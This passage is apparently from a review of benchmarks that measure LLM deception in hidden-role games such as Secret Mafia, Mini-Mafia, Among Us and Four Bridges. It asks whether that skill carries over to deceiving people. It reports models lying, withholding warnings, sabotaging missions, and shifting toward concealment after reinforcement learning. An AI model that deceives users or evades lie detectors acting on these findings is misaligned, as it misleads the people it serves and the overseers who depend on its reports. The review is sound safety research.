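The organisers recommend that future competitions report clean games separately and list how often each agent and its opponents forfeit. Counting only clean games would leave each of the top Efficient agents with one game. The final stage had 438 clean games, almost all in the Unlimited division, which might be enough for a rough comparison of the agents that played most. However, the sample is biased towards short games, because long games give agents more chances to make errors, and short games test sustained deception the least.

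Another option is to cancel faulty games. Since March 2026, Clocktower Radio (2026), the leaderboard for Blood on the Clocktower, has cancelled a game when an agent's errors persist after several tries. This stops a faulty agent from affecting other players' ratings, but the faulty agent also escapes any penalty. Cancelling every game with an error would have left almost no games to rate in the Efficient pool.

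The organisers released MG-Ref, a fixed set of opponents with a schedule of games, for future agents. In Secret Mafia, a new agent plays 96 games against frozen copies of the top four Efficient agents: RLGaming, Tungsten, Odyssean and Revac-online. Since the game needs six players, one of the four appears twice in each game. The new agent plays four games for each combination of duplicated opponent and its own seat (4 × 6 × 4 = 96).

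The opponents' ratings stay fixed while the new agent's rating changes. Fixed random seeds give every new agent the same sequence of roles, so none is dealt better roles than another. The results include win rates by role and the same error counts as the tables above.

The reference agents are much more reliable than the original pool. If they forfeit at the same rates as in the final, at least one of them will forfeit in about 19 per cent of games. In the final, at least one agent forfeited in 47 per cent of RLGaming's games.

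The overall win rate from 96 games has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The new agent will be mafia in about 32 of those games, so its win rate as mafia has a margin of about 17 points. Thirty-two games are enough to detect a very good or very bad liar, but not to rank agents of similar skill.

The organisers warn that five different agents are too few for stable ratings and that a pool should have more than 15. They recommend looking at the error counts before the rating and treating the rating only as an estimate of performance against these four opponents. If TrueSkill adds up teammates' ratings here too, the rating is even harder to use, because with the opponents frozen at an average of about 20, the new agent would gain too much for winning as mafia and lose too much for losing as town. The four opponents are also 8-billion-parameter models from 2025, which a leading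 model of late 2026 would probably beat easily.

### Mini-Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) avoids most of these problems by making the game much smaller. Its Mini-Mafia, described here from the May 2026 version, has one mafia player (the mafioso), a detective and two villagers. The night actions are fixed, so the mafioso always kills a random villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso.

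The three survivors then speak in random order for two rounds, with at most 200 characters per message, before a single secret vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the villager decides. A villager who guesses between them is right half the time, which makes the results much easier to interpret than in Secret Mafia.

Costa and Vicente give each model three scores: m for deceiving as the mafioso, d for disclosing what it knows as the detective, and v for detecting the truth as the villager. If p is the mafioso's chance of winning, their formula is

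log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d).

If the mafioso and the detective are equally convincing, m − d is zero and p is 50 per cent. If the detective is more convincing, p falls below 50 per cent, and a higher v lowers it further. A villager with v = 0 votes at random, and one with a negative v tends to believe the less convincing player. Only the difference between m and d matters, so the scores have no natural zero. Costa and Vicente set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1.

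The researchers tested ten models, which could fill the three roles in 1,000 ways. They ran 100 games for each of 140 combinations, always with the same model in at least two of the roles. They then checked whether the formula could predict results for combinations they had left out. Its mean squared error was 0.0073, which means a typical miss of about 8.5 percentage points. With 100 games per combination, chance alone would cause misses of about 4.5 points.

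This result is better than the paper suggests. Costa and Vicente report a 76.6 per cent improvement over always predicting a 50 per cent chance, which they score at 0.0312. Calculated from their published win counts, that prediction would score about 0.052. The 0.0312 figure matches a harder baseline, always predicting the mafioso's overall win rate of 35 per cent.

### A worked case

The formula implies that changing the villager should scale every matchup by the same factor. This can be roughly checked by hand from the win counts with GPT-5 Mini and Grok 3 Mini as villagers.

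When GPT-5 Mini played the mafioso and the detective, the mafioso won 35 per cent of games if GPT-5 Mini was also the villager and 2 per cent if Grok was. The log-odds of these win rates are −0.62 and −3.89, so Grok's v should be about 6.3 times GPT-5 Mini's. The table uses this factor to predict the mafioso's win rate in other games with Grok as the villager.

| Model playing mafioso and detective | Observed with GPT-5 Mini as villager | Predicted with Grok as villager | Observed with Grok as villager |
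|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 44% | 18% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 43% | 15% | 24% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 34% | 2% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 78% | 30% |

The first prediction is exactly right, and the next two are 9 and 6 points too low. The prediction for Mistral is far off, but it depends on a very uncertain number. With only 100 games, the mafioso's true win rate with GPT-5 Mini as villager could be 45 per cent instead of 55, which would make the prediction 22 per cent. Costa and Vicente fit all the scores together on 14,000 games, which makes their estimates much more stable.

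The Mistral case also shows that, oddly, the formula predicts a good detector will be fooled more often than a bad one when the mafioso is more convincing than the detective. This is because the formula equates good detection with responding strongly to the more convincing player.

### Who did well at what

The three scores produce different rankings. Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, at 85.7 per cent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst at 50.6 per cent, about the same as guessing. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective it was "leaning toward believing" the accusation, then voted against the detective. A single overall rating would hide poor detection in a model that does well in other roles.

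GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosing, revealing its finding in the first round in 99.8 per cent of its games as detective. In 69.9 per cent of games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. The disclosure score therefore partly measures whether a model reveals anything at all.

Costa and Vicente also looked at effects unrelated to skill. The players were called Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana, and Bob won 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent for Diana. That gap is small but probably real. The paper also reports a mild advantage for male names, but the difference is 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

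The order of speaking had a much larger effect. The mafioso won 41.5 per cent of games when it spoke last, 36.4 per cent when the villager did, and 28.3 per cent when the detective did. Because the order was random, who spoke last must have caused the difference. The 13-point gap between the mafioso speaking last and the detective speaking last is larger than the gap between many of the models. A fair test of Secret Mafia should therefore also rotate the speaking order, and MG-Ref rotates the new agent's seat.

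The scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, the new deception scores correlated at only 0.5 with the old ones. Invalid answers can distort the results as well. The software replaces an unreadable vote with a random one, so a model that often gets the format wrong will look like a poor detector.

Mini-Mafia separates lying from detecting lies more cleanly than the MindGames rankings do, but it leaves out most of what makes a false identity hard to keep up. The mafioso has no partner to protect, speaks only twice and never plays a second day, so the deception score measures how well a model can deflect one true accusation.

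## What lying in a game shows about lying elsewhere

For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a Mafia ranking matters mainly if a model that deceives other players well could also mislead customers, employers or safety inspectors.

### Ability, inclination and permission

A model's capability is what it can do when asked or rewarded, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. A model that can invent an excellent alibi may never mislead a user, and one that often misleads users may do it so clumsily that they notice. Secret Mafia gives two players roles that require lying and rewards winning, so a good result as mafia is mainly evidence of capability.

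The game also permits deception. All six players know that two of them have something to hide, so when player 5 in the example game calls itself a villager, player 4 has reason to doubt it. A customer who asks an online assistant about a product's faults expects an honest answer. People are harder to fool when they are on their guard, so a game may understate how well a model could deceive someone who trusts it. On the other hand, a model trained to be honest with users may lie freely in a game because the rules allow it, so its behaviour there would be a poor guide to how it treats users.

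### The argument for a wider warning

The case for taking the scores seriously outside the game runs as follows:

1. The mafia role demands deception.
2. A model that wins as mafia is therefore good at deceiving.
3. This ability carries over to situations outside the game.
4. Scores in the game therefore give warning of what models could do elsewhere.

The conclusion is only about capability. Even if all three premises are true, a model with a high score might never deceive anyone unasked.

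A mafia player in Secret Mafia almost certainly has to deceive the others to win, since one that admitted its role would probably be voted out at once. Impostors in the game Among Us are in the same position. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of that game with five crewmates and two impostors. Their prompts gave the rules and each side's goal but no examples of deception, and the impostors still misled the crew.

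A reader of the online post about *Among Us* objected that models are trained on a lot of text about how people play impostors, and suggested neutral names such as "role a" for the impostor and "tag out" for killing. If the reader is right, the models may be imitating a role from their training data. That would weaken any conclusion about their propensity to deceive, but it matters less for their capability, because someone planning a fraud could also give a model a role to play.

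The second premise is weaker. Some wins are hard to explain without skill at deception, such as GPT-5's results as a wolf in Foaster's games or the schemes in Blood on the Clocktower. But mafia players also win through random votes and other players' invalid moves. In Among Us, impostors also win if time runs out, and crewmates also win if they finish their tasks. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso still use wins as an impostor to rate deception and as a crewmate to rate detection. Their finding that reinforcement learning improves models' deception much more than their detection depends on those ratings.

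Mirakhor found only a weak link between a model's rating as an impostor and how far it lowered suspicion of itself, and the link was no stronger under two other rating methods. The rating was more closely linked to how well the model survived (a correlation of 0.47).

A model could also score well at Secret Mafia without ever misleading a user outside the game, just as honest people bluff at poker. A low score may reflect reluctance to lie rather than inability.

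### Does the ability carry over?

Researchers disagree about the third premise. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso write in their post that the ability to deceive "probably generalizes from games to elsewhere". *Lies We Can See* (2026), which studies a version of Among Us in which players also see and move, more cautiously calls what it measures "game-bounded behavioral deception". A player that pretends to do a task, for example, may just be playing well.

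Some evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained one set to distinguish between a model told to pretend to be honest and one told to pretend to be dishonest when given factual questions. They then applied the probes to the game Among Us. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, *Among Us*, such probes consistently reached an AUROC above 95 per cent, even when applied only to the deceptive statement, without the reasoning before it.

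AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen deceptive statement a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. A detector with an AUROC slightly above 95 per cent might catch 90 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of honest statements. Such a detector works well in a game full of lies. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, as might be true outside the game, 11 of every 12 flagged statements would be honest.

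The result suggests that lying in the game and pretending to be dishonest look similar inside a model. But both are permitted forms of dishonesty, so the probes might miss lies told without permission.

The probes may also have detected the impostor role rather than deception. In the first version of the study, the labels for deception almost matched the roles, and a probe trained on the roles reached 100 per cent for deception but only 86 per cent for lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the problem. A stricter test would compare an impostor's lies with the same impostor's true statements.

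Training experiments test transfer more directly. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-4B imitate winning turns by three stronger models in three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether its side won. Qwen3-4B's win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33 to 81 per cent in those games, and from 39 to 54 per cent in three hidden-role games it had never trained on.

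The gain in the new games is uncertain. A second run with the same settings was back at 38 per cent after the same amount of training, and ten runs with a lighter method ended at 46 per cent on average. The results also depend on which side the model played. The table shows win rates over all six games. Qwen3.8-27B was never an opponent in training.

| Side | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
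|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (must find the hidden players) | Gemma-3-27B | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden (must avoid being found) | Gemma-3-27B | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

What the majority side learned from winning also worked against the new opponent. The hidden side kept its earlier gain from imitation, but what it then learned from winning worked only against the opponent it had trained with. If deception learned this way fails against a different model in the same games, it may not work on people in other situations either.

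He and colleagues also tested the model outside games, in 290 conversations from the AI-LieDar benchmark. In each, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zip.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
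| After 240 rounds | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning did not clearly change how often the model was truthful, but it shifted the model's lies from outright falsehoods to partial lies, meaning concealment and evasion. In the games, He and colleagues see a similar change. Hidden players stated fewer known falsehoods but more often accused players they knew to be innocent, and the game record could not disprove these accusations.

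This suggests that habits learned in games can affect behaviour elsewhere. But there was no control model trained in the same way on games without deception, so it is unclear whether learning to deceive caused the change. The test also measures the model's tendency to lie more than its ability to deceive, because it records whether the model lied, not whether anyone believed it. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the answers.

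### Human judges in RogueAI

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) had visitors to an Italian science festival play a detective questioning two agents, both running on GPT-4.1, about an incident such as a stolen password. Players could ask each agent up to four questions. One agent had to tell the truth, while the other could deceive but did not have to. Both were told that the detective would permanently shut off whichever one seemed guilty.

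Players identified the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6 per cent. With a margin of error of about five points, that is only a little better than guessing. When the agent posed as a superhero in one scenario, players were right 46.7 per cent of the time, but the differences between scenarios could be due to chance. Players who accused an agent directly were right less often than those who didn't (50.6 against 60.2 per cent). Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation gives the agent a chance to deny it convincingly.

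The deceptive agent hedged in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 17 per cent for the truthful one, and asked three times as many questions back. A simple classifier using such features and the length of answers was right 75.6 per cent of the time, but it had been trained on hundreds of games with known outcomes, while the visitors had no training.

These players knew that one agent might be lying, and people who expect honesty would presumably do no better. But a wrong verdict does not always mean that a lie succeeded, because the deceptive agent could win without lying and the truthful one sometimes had an embarrassing secret. The study also used only one model, so it can't show whether better Mafia players are better at fooling people.

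### Deceiving without being told to

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measures the propensity to deceive with a game that has no deceptive role. Four agents talk for 35 seconds, then each chooses among three food rooms and a death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent who chooses the death room loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is.

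The informed agent has a reason to keep quiet. If all four agents avoid the death room, at least two of them must share a food room, but if one enters it, the other three can each have a food room to themselves. The informed agent can still get the full 2 points after warning everyone if the others agree to leave it a food room.

Eight models each played 49 games as the informed agent. They acted deceptively in 73 per cent of games on average, ranging from 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A company's more capable models were not more honest than its less capable ones.

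Few of these cases were lies in the traditional sense. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. Grok 4.6 usually withheld what it knew or went along with a plan that sent another agent to the death room. The two Claude models usually suggested the death room to another agent. The main deceptive act was a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge in only one of the 392 games.

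Small changes to the prompts had large effects. When all the agents learned that one of them knew the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90 per cent to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But the number of games with false statements of this kind rose from 1 to 42, and nearly all of these statements were denials by the informed agent that it knew anything. Direct questions seem to have pushed models towards either honesty or an outright lie.

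The 73 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often these models would deceive people in ordinary use. The prompt told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, so a model might have thought the game permitted deception. Telling the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's rate, which fell to 76 per cent. The other models may have cared little about the harm, or may not have taken deaths in a game seriously.

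A model's tendency to lie also varies between games. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested how often three models broke their promises in six repeated games, and each model's rate ranged from almost never to almost always, depending on the game. A model's record in one game may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another, let alone outside games.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose whether to cooperate or secretly sabotage a group's missions, in ten settings such as childcare and loan decisions. It scores the choice to sabotage separately from skill at deception. Unlike a win rate in Secret Mafia, this can distinguish a model that is reluctant to lie from one that lies unconvincingly. All 12 models tested were willing to lie to reach their goals, but they may still have recognised that they were playing a game, despite the realistic settings.

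### Honesty training and its effect on the score

Casey and colleagues also tested two ways to make a model more honest. With Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent, deception occurred in 86 per cent of games. Further training that favoured honest answers, even when the model's input was deliberately disturbed, reduced this to 6 per cent. Activation steering pushed the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honesty, without changing its weights. The strongest steering reduced deception to zero.

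Both methods came from work outside this game, which is some evidence that honesty in different settings has a common basis within a model. This is stronger evidence than the probes offer, because the researchers changed the model's behaviour, while the probes only detected a pattern. But it concerns the model's tendency to deceive, and a model made more honest may still be able to deceive when told to.

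The honest versions did worse in the game. The original model had a food room to itself in 80 per cent of games, compared with 37 per cent after honesty training and 27 per cent with the strongest steering. The rules explain part of this gap, since at most two agents can be alone when all four avoid the death room. Casey and colleagues also note that the other agents responded faster and could take the good rooms first. A ranking by points would still have put the most honest versions last.

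### Could the games teach models to deceive?

Training agents to win games of deception could make models more dangerous if the deception carries over to other settings. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, argue that techniques for building trust and manipulating beliefs in games could also be used for fraud or disinformation. They base this on a review of 18 papers, which found similar training methods and goals in harmless and harmful applications. This makes transfer plausible, but the review did not test whether training a system on a game makes it better at deceiving people elsewhere.

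Golechha and Garriga-Alonso expect the ability to deceive to generalise, but they consider the risk fairly low. They argue that a model trained to deceive in their game would be no better at economically valuable work, so it would remain a curiosity. Their NeurIPS slides on *Among Us* list, as future work, training models to be "superhuman deceptive" in order to study them.

That reassurance holds only if nobody uses the trained models for anything else. He and colleagues train on social games because they hope to improve agents' social skills in general. They advise anyone using such training outside research to monitor how deceptive behaviour changes both in and out of games.

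The same worry applies, to a lesser degree, to published game records. RLGaming's success in training a small model on a stronger model's games shows that small models can learn from such records. But the MindGames records come from 2025 models, so the leading models of late 2026, which already deceive much better, would probably learn little from them.

The same records can help train lie detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on 28 sources, one of which was Among Us games. The detectors also worked outside games, but with so many sources it is hard to know how much the games contributed. *AVCORP* (2026), also intended for training detectors, pairs statements labelled by deceptive tactic with reasoning about what others believe. However, Candussio and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model with a lie detector could make it either more honest or better at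 evading the detector.

Starace and colleagues propose four levels of risk for research on deception, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Secret Mafia seems to belong on the second level, which covers extended deception in closed settings or with consenting participants. From the third level up, researchers would have to develop ways to detect deception alongside any new ability to deceive.

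### Tests that would settle the question

The table compares the main settings by whether anyone assigns or permits deception and whether the listener expects it.

| Setting | Deception assigned or permitted? | Does the listener expect lies? | Who is the listener? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | Assigned by the role | Yes | Models |
| RogueAI | Permitted | Yes | People |
| Four Bridges, basic version | Neither, but the informed agent's knowledge is secret | Not told to | Models |
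| AI-LieDar, as used by He and colleagues | Neither, but the assistant has a reason to conceal | Probably not | A model playing a person |

No model in these settings tries to deceive real people who expect honesty. None of the studies compares how well the same models lie in a hidden-role game with how well they deceive such people.

A comparison of this kind would need about 29 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Researchers would also have to control for general ability, because a more capable model may do better at both tasks without being especially good at deception.

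A training experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could train one copy of a model to win as mafia and another to win as town, then measure how well each could persuade people of a harmless falsehood. If the mafia copy improved more than the town copy, its practice at deception would have carried over. The experiment should also record how often each copy lies when nobody asks it to, since training could change how often a model lies without making it better at lying. Researchers could not tell participants about the deception in advance but could reveal it immediately afterwards, as in the studies that Starace and colleagues place at their lowest risk level.
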